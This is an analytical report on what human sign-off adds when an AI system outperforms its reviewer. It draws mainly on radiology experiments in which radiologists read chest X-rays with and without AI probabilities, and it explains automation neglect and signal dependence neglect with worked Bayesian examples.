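# Human sign-off when the automated system outperforms its reviewer

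## What does it mean to approve the work of a system that outperforms you?

Sign-off is a named person's approval, which an organisation requires before it releases a result or acts on it. When an automated system produced the result, the person who approves, changes or rejects it is the reviewer, and a decision to reject or replace the system's output is an override. Sign-off is easy to justify while the reviewer is a better judge than the system, but what it adds is less clear once the system makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

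Radiology has the best measurements of this situation. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were for radiology. Reading an X-ray or other scan is also a small, repeatable decision that researchers can score. They can compare the software working by itself (AI alone), the radiologist working without it (human alone), and the radiologist deciding after seeing its output (human with AI). Radiologists with AI can do worse than the AI alone.

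### Reading and signing

A radiology reading starts when the physician treating a patient orders an image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the largest source of evidence on this report's questions, says the physician's notes range from nothing to a request to look for one specific disease. The radiologist views the image, reads the clinical history (symptoms, vital signs, laboratory results) and forms a judgement. The history matters because images are ambiguous. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more probable.

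The radiologist then dictates a report. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests that the report include the relevant clinical information, the findings, any limits of the examination, a comparison with earlier images, and an "impression" that gives a diagnosis or a list of candidate diagnoses. A preliminary report may go out first if the patient needs immediate care. The final report is the definitive record, which the radiologist should proofread and sign, usually electronically. Some hospitals split the work between two people. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one where a junior physician drafts the report and a senior physician checks and signs it, which releases it to clinicians and patients.

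The College treats interpretation as the act of an individual physician. It holds that radiologic technologists, nurses and other non-physicians should not interpret images, even in a draft that only the radiologist will read. Software that drafts reports seems inconsistent with this position, since it produces the kind of draft that the College says non-physicians should not write.

### What the software puts out

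The most common output in the research literature is a probability. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues worked with CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. For each new X-ray, it estimates the probability that each of several conditions is present. It uses only the image, so the cough in the example above doesn't affect its estimates.

To turn a probability into a flag, somebody picks a threshold, say 0.5, and has the software report "disease" for everything above it. This discards information, because 0.55 and 0.98 produce the same flag. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, argues in Knowable Magazine that tools should report their confidence because no radiologist can know the quirks of many different systems. Other tools direct a clinician's attention by marking parts of an image that may show an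 abnormality. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives guidance to makers of this detection software. Newer systems write prose. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied one that produced a full draft report within seconds of the X-ray.

None of these outputs covers the whole job. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, points out that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. The claim that a system is "more accurate than the radiologist" is therefore always about a particular task, such as finding one condition on one type of image.

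### How to score a reader

In an invented example, 1,000 people have a chest scan to check for a disease, and 50 of them have it. An AI and a radiologist each read all 1,000 scans separately.

| | AI alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found, of 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Diseased scans missed | 5 | 10 |
| Healthy scans cleared, of 950 | 912 | 893 |
| False alarms | 38 | 57 |
| Total errors | 43 | 67 |

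Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader finds. The AI finds 45 of 50, or 90%, and the radiologist finds 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears. The AI clears 912 of 950, or 96%, and the radiologist clears 94%. Judging a reader requires both figures, because one who declared every scan healthy without looking would make only 50 errors, fewer than the radiologist, but would miss every diseased case.

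The rarity of a disease also affects how likely a flag is to be right. In the example, 45 of the AI's 83 flags are right. Huang and colleagues tested real software on 97,651 X-rays, without alerting clinicians to its results. It was meant to flag cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) that were unexpected and needed prompt attention. The software flagged 24 of the 33 such cases, a sensitivity of 72.7%, and its specificity was 99.9%. Yet fewer than a third of its 78 flags were for such cases, although 56 of the 78 patients did have a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report.

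Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare readers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The 50 diseased and 950 healthy scans form 47,500 such pairs, and a reader with an AUC of 0.85 puts 40,375 of them in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

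Often nobody knows for certain which 50 scans show disease, although all of this assumes that somebody does. An enlarged heart, for instance, can be seen only on imaging, in chest surgery or at autopsy. Where a confirming test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients who already look ill, so the results come from an unrepresentative group. Researchers therefore score readings against a diagnostic standard, which is often the pooled opinion of several experts. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to estimate the probability of each condition in each of 324 patients, and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 0.5.

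Using a panel of five specialists as the standard is sensible, since most patients would presumably do better with the panel's average view than with one radiologist's. But an AI then "outperforms" a radiologist by agreeing more closely with the panel, and a radiologist who correctly spots something the panel overlooked is marked wrong.

### Better on average, wrong in particular cases

A reviewer's usefulness depends on whether the AI and the radiologist misread the same scans, which can't be determined from the error totals in the table. Suppose they both misread the same 20 scans. Then the AI alone misreads another 23, and the radiologist alone misreads another 47. The radiologist is clearly the worse reader, but is still right on more than half of the scans the AI gets wrong.

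The argument that review improves accuracy depends on those 23 scans. If the radiologist overrode the AI only on those, the errors would fall from 43 to 20. But the two readers disagree on 70 scans, and the radiologist has no way to know which 23 to override. Overriding the AI on all 70 would raise the total to 67.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, makes the hopeful version of this argument in Knowable Magazine. He imagines a tool that detects 95% of lung nodules while radiologists detect 90%. He expects the radiologist to catch some of the 5% the tool missed, because human and machine intelligence are different in kind.

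A weaker reader can be right where a stronger one is wrong for two reasons. The reviewer may know something that never reached the system, such as the clinical history or how the patient looked in person, or may work from the same image but make different mistakes. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) tested for the second possibility in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, looking for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The radiologists had only the X-rays, and over the whole set they did no better than the algorithms. On 148 of the scans (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported disease. Some of these patients were healthy by the diagnostic standard, and the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those healthy patients.

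Alur and colleagues score readers by the correlation between their answers and the standard. Every radiologist beat every algorithm in this group on that measure, but the algorithms were easy to beat because a reader who gives the same answer for every scan scores zero. The error counts were much closer. The published rates fit a group of 106 diseased and 42 healthy scans, which means 42 errors for each algorithm and 41, 51 and 41 for the radiologists, who also missed disease that the algorithms had caught. So the radiologists' readings contained information that the algorithms' answers lacked, but replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have gained almost nothing.

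Agarwal and colleagues also found, in a much larger group of 227 radiologists, that human judgement contained useful information missing from the AI's output. This was true even of the many radiologists who were less accurate than the AI. Among cases to which the AI gave roughly the same probability, radiologists who had not seen its output still gave higher probabilities to the patients whom the expert panel counted as diseased.

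### What the reviewer does before signing

Reviewers can do very different amounts of work before signing. At one end, the reviewer makes their own decision with the system's output in view. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists looked at the X-ray and the AI's probabilities together, then entered their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The FDA's guidance distinguishes concurrent reading, in which the software's marks are on the image from the start, from second reading, in which the radiologist reads the image unaided before seeing the marks. In either case, the reviewer has to produce an answer that researchers can score.

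Approving or overriding a finished output is a different task, because the system's answer stands unless the reviewer objects. The radiologists studied by Huang and colleagues could open the AI's draft in their usual software, verify it and edit it. Their edits came to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays, though this count does not distinguish corrected diagnoses from changes in wording. But the format lets reviewers do much less. Kottler says her team talks to radiologists who accept the AI's result 99 times in 100 when the tool is only 95% accurate.

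An override doesn't prove that the system was wrong, either. In one large chest X-ray study, summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers judged reports by an AI and by radiologists. They accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. If reviewers reject their colleagues' work almost as often as the software's, a rejection alone shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the report.

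The lightest form of sign-off is checking a sample, where a person examines some of the results and the rest go out based on what the sample showed. Huang and colleagues used such a check to judge report quality. Radiologists graded 800 randomly chosen reports without knowing who had written them or whether the AI had helped. (All the raters of a report gave it the same clinical grade only 61% of the time.) A sample gives a good estimate of how often a system errs but does little to stop individual errors. Someone who rechecks 100 of the 1,000 scans in the example will come across about four of the AI's 43 mistakes, and the other 39 or so will go out. The approval therefore applies mainly to the system or the batch, and only loosely to any one patient's result.

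### Approving research

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks such as designing experiments, writing code, analysing results or proving theorems. A person who supervises one may have to approve several things. Suppose the agent's task is to find out whether a new training method makes a model more reliable. It first proposes a plan, and approving the plan means judging that the question is worth the money and that the experiment could answer it. Approving the code means vouching that it does what the plan describes and is safe to run. Approving a result means accepting that the numbers came from that code and support the conclusion. Finally, the reviewer approves a published claim, which other people will rely on and which usually appears under somebody's name.

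Each of these can take the form of a fresh decision, a yes or no to finished work, or a spot check. The agent may be more competent than the reviewer at every stage, writing better code or finding more flaws in a design. But there is usually no way to score the work. A radiologist reads thousands of broadly similar images, and a panel can supply an answer for each. A research plan is closer to a one-off, and if the research is worthwhile, nobody already knows the answer. That makes it harder to establish who outperforms whom, and harder still to count the cases in which the weaker party was right. The question about sign-off is still whether it improves the result and, if not, what it is for.

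## What happened when radiologists read X-rays with a more accurate AI?

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities for some readings but not for others. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its output did not make them more accurate on average.

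The radiologists read X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. Comparing these four conditions separates the value of the AI's reading from the value of the clinical history, which the AI never had. The history was sometimes brief. One physician's note gave an age, a sex and "chest pain", and another contained only "Trauma".

The radiologists gave their probabilities by moving a slider, and made a recommendation about treatment or follow-up only for conditions they had not ruled out. The main results cover airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of a lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest), two broad categories for which the AI also gave a probability. Each was present in about 15% of patients, according to the expert panel that set the diagnostic standard. The experiment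 produced 41,920 readings of these two categories.

### Reading the same patient twice

Every radiologist worked under all four conditions. Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so if one group had read with the AI and another without it, differences in skill could have hidden the AI's effect unless both groups were very large. Paying for that many radiologists' time would have been expensive.

In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This is enough to measure the AI's average effect, but not to tell how a particular radiologist would have read a particular patient's X-rays without the AI.

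Two smaller groups did read the same patients with and without the AI. At VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare company, 33 staff radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it. Agarwal (2022) registered the plan for the Vietnamese sessions in advance, in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote that repeating patients also lets researchers study whether radiologists give the AI's information too much or too little weight.

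A radiologist who reads a patient four times might remember what the AI predicted last time, but the two-week gaps seem to have prevented this. In the second session, radiologists moved towards the AI's probability if it was on the screen, but not if they had seen it only in the first session. The 35 radiologists who always read without the AI first had no AI prediction to remember, but their second readings might have changed just because they looked again. The AI's effect on accuracy did not differ detectably between the three groups.

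### Training and payment

All the participants outside Vietnam came through teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. About 60% of the 227 had used AI tools for radiology before.

During training, participants read instructions, watched a video, saw how the AI had performed in earlier research, and looked at 50 example X-rays alongside its predictions. Before they could start, they had to correctly answer a set of true-or-false questions, including one that checked they knew the AI did not use the clinical history. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice. Confusion about the AI or outright distrust of it is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

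The researchers paid the teleradiology companies roughly $10 per patient, and the companies paid the radiologists by the piece. The Vietnamese radiologists received no payment. A random subset of the others could win a $120 bonus for accuracy. To decide who won, the researchers averaged the squared gaps between a radiologist's probabilities and the correct answers, drew a random number, and paid the bonus if the number was larger than the average. Under this rule, radiologists had the best chance of winning if they reported the probabilities they believed. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without the AI.

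### No gain on average

Agarwal and colleagues estimated what a radiologist and the AI could achieve together by calculating how best to weight their two probabilities, using each radiologist's readings with the history but without the AI. This ideal combination had an AUC of 0.88 and beat 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and beat 78%. The modest gain over the AI alone, which the radiologists did not achieve, would put about three more pairs of patients in every hundred in the right order.

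When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probability estimates differed from the AI's by 0.21 on average. Showing them the AI's output narrowed this gap by 18.3%.

Radiologists did not become more accurate when they saw the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, which counts as 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. A radiologist who gives a diseased patient a probability of 0.3 has an error of 0.7. With only the X-ray, the average error was 0.226. Showing the AI's output raised it by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the true effect probably lies between a 2% reduction in error and a 5% increase. This range is narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit. Clinical history cut the error by 0.009, or 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the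 AI.

Scoring the same data differently gives a small gain, though the average benefit is still close to zero. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) converted each probability to a yes or no using a cutoff of 0.5 and included all 15 findings the AI predicted. Radiologists agreed with the panel 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about 5% fewer errors. Some of that gain could come from seeing the cases again, since 35 radiologists always used the AI on their second look. Agarwal and colleagues kept the probabilities, pooled 13 of these findings, and found no improvement.

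### How the gains and losses cancelled

Showing radiologists the AI's prediction had an average effect of zero on their accuracy, but the effect depended on the probability the AI gave. When that probability was below 0.2, meaning the AI was fairly confident that the condition was absent, seeing it reduced radiologists' error. When it was between 0.2 and 0.6, seeing it increased their error and led to more wrong decisions about treatment.

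An invented example shows how the AI's benefits and harms can cancel out. Suppose the AI is confident in 60 out of 100 readings and lowers the error by 0.02 in each. In the other 40, it is uncertain and raises the error by 0.03 in each. The total decrease and the total increase are both 1.2, so the average error stays the same even though the AI affected every reading.

The losses are harder to explain than the gains. Someone who understood exactly how informative the AI was would never do worse on average after seeing its prediction, because they could always ignore it. But when the AI gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates.

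Part of the problem may be that the AI's probabilities were too high. In the largest group, they averaged about 0.31, while the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of the patients and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. AUC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on how the AI ranks patients, and inflated probabilities can leave that ranking unchanged. A radiologist who took a prediction of 0.4 to mean that 40 in 100 such patients have the condition would probably have overestimated the risk. The experiment didn't test whether correcting the probabilities before showing them to radiologists would have removed the losses.

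Agarwal and colleagues also split the readings by how confident the radiologist was without the AI. The AI improved the readings of radiologists who were unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who were confident that a condition was absent. This is weaker evidence, because some of the pattern would appear even if the AI had no effect. If a radiologist gives a healthy patient an unusually low probability of having the condition, partly by chance, a second reading will tend to be higher, and so less accurate, with or without an AI. Martin points out a related problem, that an unusually poor unaided reading makes the radiologist look less able and the AI look more helpful. Splitting the readings by the AI's prediction avoids this, since that prediction is the same in both readings.

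### AI alone, human alone and human with AI

When the AI's probability was below 0.2, the radiologists had a smaller error with the AI's prediction than without it, but the AI alone had the smallest error, so they would have done better still to copy its prediction.

When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone did better than either the AI alone or radiologists who could see its output. Too few patients had an AI probability above 0.8 for a firm comparison in that range.

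So having the radiologist decide with the AI's prediction in view was not the best option in either of these ranges. This finding leads Agarwal and colleagues to consider dividing cases between the radiologist and the AI.

The error measure favors the AI when it is confident that disease is absent. Because the panel found each category in only about 15% of patients, a reader who answered zero for everyone would have an average error of about 0.15, well below the 0.226 that radiologists had with only the X-ray, but would miss every diseased patient. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee good care, and radiologists have reason to lean towards caution. Their treatment choices imply that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed disease. The results for treatment decisions are a useful check because lowering an estimate from 0.1 to 0 doesn't improve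 them, and they show the same losses when the AI was uncertain.

### Whose opinion counts as correct?

The diagnostic standard is the pooled opinion of five chest radiologists, who could be wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards. Two of these compared each radiologist with the average reading of the other participants. One used readings made with the clinical history, and the other used readings of the X-ray only. All the changes in the table below have a standard error of 0.004.

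| Standard | Radiologists the AI beat | Change in error from AI | Change in error from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average above 0.5 (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel's average above 0.3 | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Only cases where the panel was clearly on one side of 0.5 | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

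The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists depends heavily on whose readings count as correct. If the other participants' readings are used instead of the panel's, the AI falls slightly below the middle of the group. The panel has advantages as a standard, because its members were more specialised and scoring participants against each other gives them credit for mistakes they share. The main analysis also put the AI at a disadvantage, since the panel had the clinical history and the AI did not. Still, the 78% figure would change with a different standard. It is also not very precise, because radiologists in the largest group read X-rays for only 30 patients each without the AI, and few of those patients had either condition.

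The AI's rank also varied by condition. It beat 69% of radiologists on each of the two broad categories, 89% on atelectasis and only 43% on pneumothorax.

The lack of improvement holds up much better. The AI had no clear benefit under any standard in the table, and it did clear harm under the last one. The most favourable result, a reduction in error of about 3%, came from using the panel's average probability as the standard instead of turning it into a yes or no. The AI also still broadly helped when it was confident and hurt when it was uncertain under most of these changes.

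The benefit of clinical history is less certain than it appears in the paper's summary. It disappears in the last row of the table, as expected, because the people who set that standard hadn't seen the history. But it also shrinks to 0.004 when only the clear cases count. In another check, Agarwal and colleagues adjusted radiologists' probabilities to match how often the panel found disease at each level, and the benefit fell to 0.002. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The history probably did help, since it is information about the patient, but the estimated 4% reduction in error is not robust.

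The choice of conditions could also have affected the results. In January 2022, Agarwal named only wider groups of conditions as primary outcomes for the Vietnamese sessions. The two broad categories were added in June 2022, when Agarwal (2022) registered the plan for the other two groups of radiologists in the teleradiology version of *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*. By then the Vietnamese sessions were due to have ended. The change looks harmless, because the AI brought no average improvement in the wider groups of conditions either. The two teleradiology groups also had only 194 radiologists instead of the planned 250.

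### An old model and an artificial task

The AI dates from 2019 and worked from X-rays shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, while the radiologists had a high-resolution image and could zoom in. Agarwal and colleagues note that it resembles commercial products that came later, but current systems may well be better. A better AI would probably be confident more often, so it would make fewer of the uncertain predictions that reduced radiologists' accuracy in this experiment. It might also leave radiologists with less to add. The experiment doesn't show how radiologists would respond to such a system, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to generative AI.

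The task also differed from ordinary work because radiologists normally write a report, and a slider may capture their views poorly. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues divided the slider into six ranges, with labels radiologists might use in a report, such as "unlikely" and "possible", and treated all answers within a range as the same. The pattern of gains and losses did not change.

The participants may have taken less care than usual because nobody's treatment depended on their answers. To check this, the researchers used software to extract diagnoses from the reports that Stanford's radiologists had written when the patients were in hospital. On the two broad categories, the participants and the original radiologists each disagreed with the panel in 19.4% of cases. The rates matched less closely on a wider set of findings, where the participants disagreed with the panel about two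 percentage points more often if "uncertain" in the original reports counts as "absent".

This is good evidence that the participants read X-rays about as well as radiologists do in practice, but not that they used the AI as they would in practice, because the Stanford reports don't show how those radiologists would have responded to its predictions. In a hospital, a radiologist might face a lawsuit for overriding a correct AI or for accepting an incorrect one. The participants also made a fresh judgement on every patient, and someone who approves a finished report may behave differently.

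Finally, people may need longer to learn how far to trust a tool. Most participants spent less than three hours on the experiment, reading 60 patients' X-rays at 2.8 minutes each. The Vietnamese radiologists had four sessions, and the AI's effect on their accuracy did not change detectably from one to the next. A longer study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), followed radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

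## Why do radiologists give a correct AI reading the wrong weight?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. One is automation neglect, giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. The other is signal dependence neglect, treating the AI's reading and one's own as independent evidence when both rest partly on the same image. The second mistake is more damaging because it can make a radiologist do worse than without the AI, whereas a radiologist who only underweighted the AI would still gain a little from seeing its reading.

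### How evidence should change a probability

Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 0.30 probability that the patient has a condition. The odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Under Bayes' rule, the radiologist should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's reading, which is how many times more likely that reading is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. If the ratio is nine, the odds rise to 3.86, which is a probability of 0.79.

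To compare real radiologists with this ideal, Agarwal and colleagues use a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980 to study how people learn from evidence. It works in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's reading) + d × log-odds without the AI

Here b is the weight the radiologist gives the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they give their own view. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

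In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. The low weight of 0.26 makes a likelihood ratio of 9 count as about 1.8, so the radiologist in the example moves in the right direction but only a third of the way, ending up at 0.46 instead of 0.79.

A little of that movement would occur whatever the AI reported. Because d is below 1, the radiologist's own estimate shifts towards 0.5 when the AI's reading appears. A radiologist who starts at 0.30 and sees an uninformative reading, with a likelihood ratio of 1, ends up at 0.32.

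### Why underweighting alone does no harm

The new probability matters for the patient only if it changes a decision. The typical radiologist in the experiment considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease. A radiologist with that view should recommend treatment or follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one third.

At 0.30, the radiologist in the example would do nothing, while a perfect reasoner who saw the AI's reading would treat. A radiologist whose only mistake is automation neglect, with b = 0.26 and d = 1, reaches 0.43 and also treats. If the AI's evidence were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a perfect reasoner would reach 0.39 and treat, while the neglectful radiologist would reach only 0.32 and do nothing. The neglectful radiologist would then waste the AI's information but make the same decision as without the AI.

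In general, if d = 1 and b is between 0 and 1, the radiologist's new estimate lies between their old one and the one a perfect reasoner would reach. So whenever the AI changes their decision, it would have changed a perfect reasoner's decision in the same way. Particular patients can still be worse off, since good evidence is sometimes misleading, but on average the radiologist can't do worse with the AI than without it.

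This guarantee doesn't hold when radiologists give the AI too much weight. Suppose b is 2 and the AI's reading has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The correct probability is 0.32, but the radiologist reaches 0.34 and treats. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the guarantee fails if d differs from 1. With the estimated d of 0.88, a radiologist who starts at 0.32 and sees an uninformative reading moves to 0.34 and changes their decision. This should matter mainly for radiologists who were already close to the threshold, and it seems too small to explain why the AI made radiologists worse whenever it was uncertain.

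### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio in the formula has to account for what the radiologist has already seen in this patient, so it can be very different from the ratio for patients in general. In the invented example below, the radiologist can see an opaque patch in some patients, and the AI gives some patients a moderate probability of disease.

| | With the disease | Without it |
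|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 1,000 |
| Moderate AI reading | 20 | 100 |
| Patients with a visible patch | 90 | 210 |
| Visible patch and moderate AI reading | 18 | 84 |

Among all patients, a moderate AI reading is evidence for disease, because it occurs in 20% of those who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 2. Among patients with a patch, it occurs in 20% of those with the disease and 40% of those without it, a ratio of 0.5. The AI also detects the patch, and it gives most patients who have both a patch and the disease a high probability of disease. Once the radiologist has noticed the patch, a moderate reading is therefore evidence against disease.

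A radiologist who sees the patch should start with a 0.30 probability of disease, because 90 of the 300 patients with a patch have the disease. After the moderate reading, the correct probability is 18 out of 102, or about 0.18. A radiologist who ignores the overlap uses the ratio of 2 and raises the estimate instead. With the estimated weights, they reach 0.36, which is above one third, so they recommend treatment for a patient they would otherwise have left untreated.

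Automation neglect alone would not cause this. A radiologist with b = 0.26 and d = 1 who used the correct ratio would move down to 0.26, a change that is too small but harmless. Trusting the AI more would not help the radiologist who ignores the overlap. With b = d = 1, that radiologist would reach 0.46, even further from the truth. In cases like this one, underweighting the AI reduces the error from double-counting, so training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the AI more could make their assessments less accurate.

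### Testing the explanation

The estimates come from the 68 radiologists who gave probabilities for the same patients with and without the AI. To estimate how much evidence the AI's reading added for each radiologist, Agarwal and colleagues trained software to predict the panel's answer from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. The added evidence is the difference between this prediction and the radiologist's unaided view. This method works only if the radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that the two readings share.

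They then fitted several versions of the formula. In one, radiologists treat the AI's reading as independent of their own. In two others, they correctly allow for the overlap but may still give the AI too little weight. The first version scored 3.25 on a statistic that measures misfit, while the other two scored 32.22 and 29.27. Formal tests rejected both in favour of the first.

The versions also make different predictions about which readings the AI should improve. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by comparing the true value of the AI's evidence to the radiologist with the value it would appear to have to someone who ignored the overlap. The table gives the change in error when radiologists saw the AI's output, so negative numbers are improvements.

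| The AI's evidence, if one ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Both mistakes | Automation neglect only | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 | −0.208 |
| Points the right way but looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 | −0.085 |

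The bottom row contains cases like the patient with the patch. If radiologists had only underweighted the AI, they should have improved on these readings, but they got worse, as the version with both mistakes predicts. That version predicts the direction of the change correctly in every row, but the changes it predicts are too small, especially in the top row. Some of the mismatch may be chance, because the unaided reading is used both to sort the cases and as the baseline for the change.

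Another possibility is that radiologists revise their estimates only upward, perhaps because they fear being sued for ruling out a disease. For example, a radiologist might always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because radiologists, on average, lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and this made them more accurate. A milder reluctance to revise downward could still contribute.

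### How firm are the two weights?

Agarwal and colleagues did not register this analysis in advance, but they repeated it for the wider group of conditions with AI predictions. The version with both mistakes again fit best. The weight on the AI was still 0.26, and that on the radiologist's own view was 1.07.

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than these figures suggest. Radiologists' probabilities averaged 0.23, well above the share of patients in whom the panel found disease. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided probabilities for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. On those figures, radiologists gave the AI almost as much weight as their own view, so automation neglect nearly disappears, though they gave too little weight to both. The version of the model in which they ignore the overlap still fit best, so the evidence for signal dependence neglect remains.

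The formula also describes what radiologists did without explaining why. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. For example, they may have taken the AI's inflated probabilities at face value, and none of the fitted versions of the formula isolates that mistake. If it is part of the explanation, correcting the AI's probabilities might help more than teaching radiologists about overlap.

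### How much overlap is too much?

Doctors can become far too confident in a diagnosis if they treat an AI's agreement as independent evidence when it isn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one reading is available, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. If the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, its agreement adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

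Amin and colleagues show mathematically that the benefit of AI assistance is the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from using that information badly. AI makes a person perform worse when the loss is larger than the value. To see when this happens, they assume that the person and the AI each draw on clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 12 clues and the person has 8 of them, λ is two thirds.

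In their model, the person has to estimate a number and knows how precise each source is, but treats the two sources as independent. The expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λA/T²

where A is the precision of the AI's reading and T is the total precision of the AI's reading, the person's own reading and what was known beforehand. The first term is the error if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

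Even a weak AI helps if less than half of its clues are familiar. If more than half are, the AI does harm until it reaches a certain precision. The table shows the case where λ is two thirds and the person's reading and the prior knowledge each have a precision of 1.

| Precision of the AI | Error, human alone | Error, AI alone | Error, human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.509 |
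| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse. When the AI equals the person, the two together beat either one alone, which is called complementarity. With the strongest AI, the person improves but would do better to copy its answer. Complementarity occurs only when the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11, and never when the overlap is above 0.75. A perfect reasoner with the same information would never do worse than the AI alone, so the person does worse in the last row only because they misuse the evidence.

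The person in this model gives the AI's reading full weight, which the radiologists did not. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, lets that weight vary in a yes-or-no task. At full weight, a weak AI can do harm once the overlap exceeds one half. At half weight, the overlap has to exceed three quarters. Underweighting protected the radiologist in the patch example in the same way. But it also wastes some of a strong AI's evidence, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner. At an overlap of one half, the AI's evidence has to be 1.62 times as informative as the person's to overtake a pair that gives it full weight, but only 1.41 times at half weight.

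Kong and colleagues also studied 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. They estimated that the workers gave the AI 0.285 of the weight that a perfect reasoner would. This is close to the 0.26 for radiologists, although the task and the model were different. The data ruled out that the workers ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't show how well they allowed for it. The overlap was small, at an estimated 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The study therefore supports the idea that people underweight AI, but doesn't really test whether radiologists double-count an X-ray.

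### Which radiologists gain from the AI?

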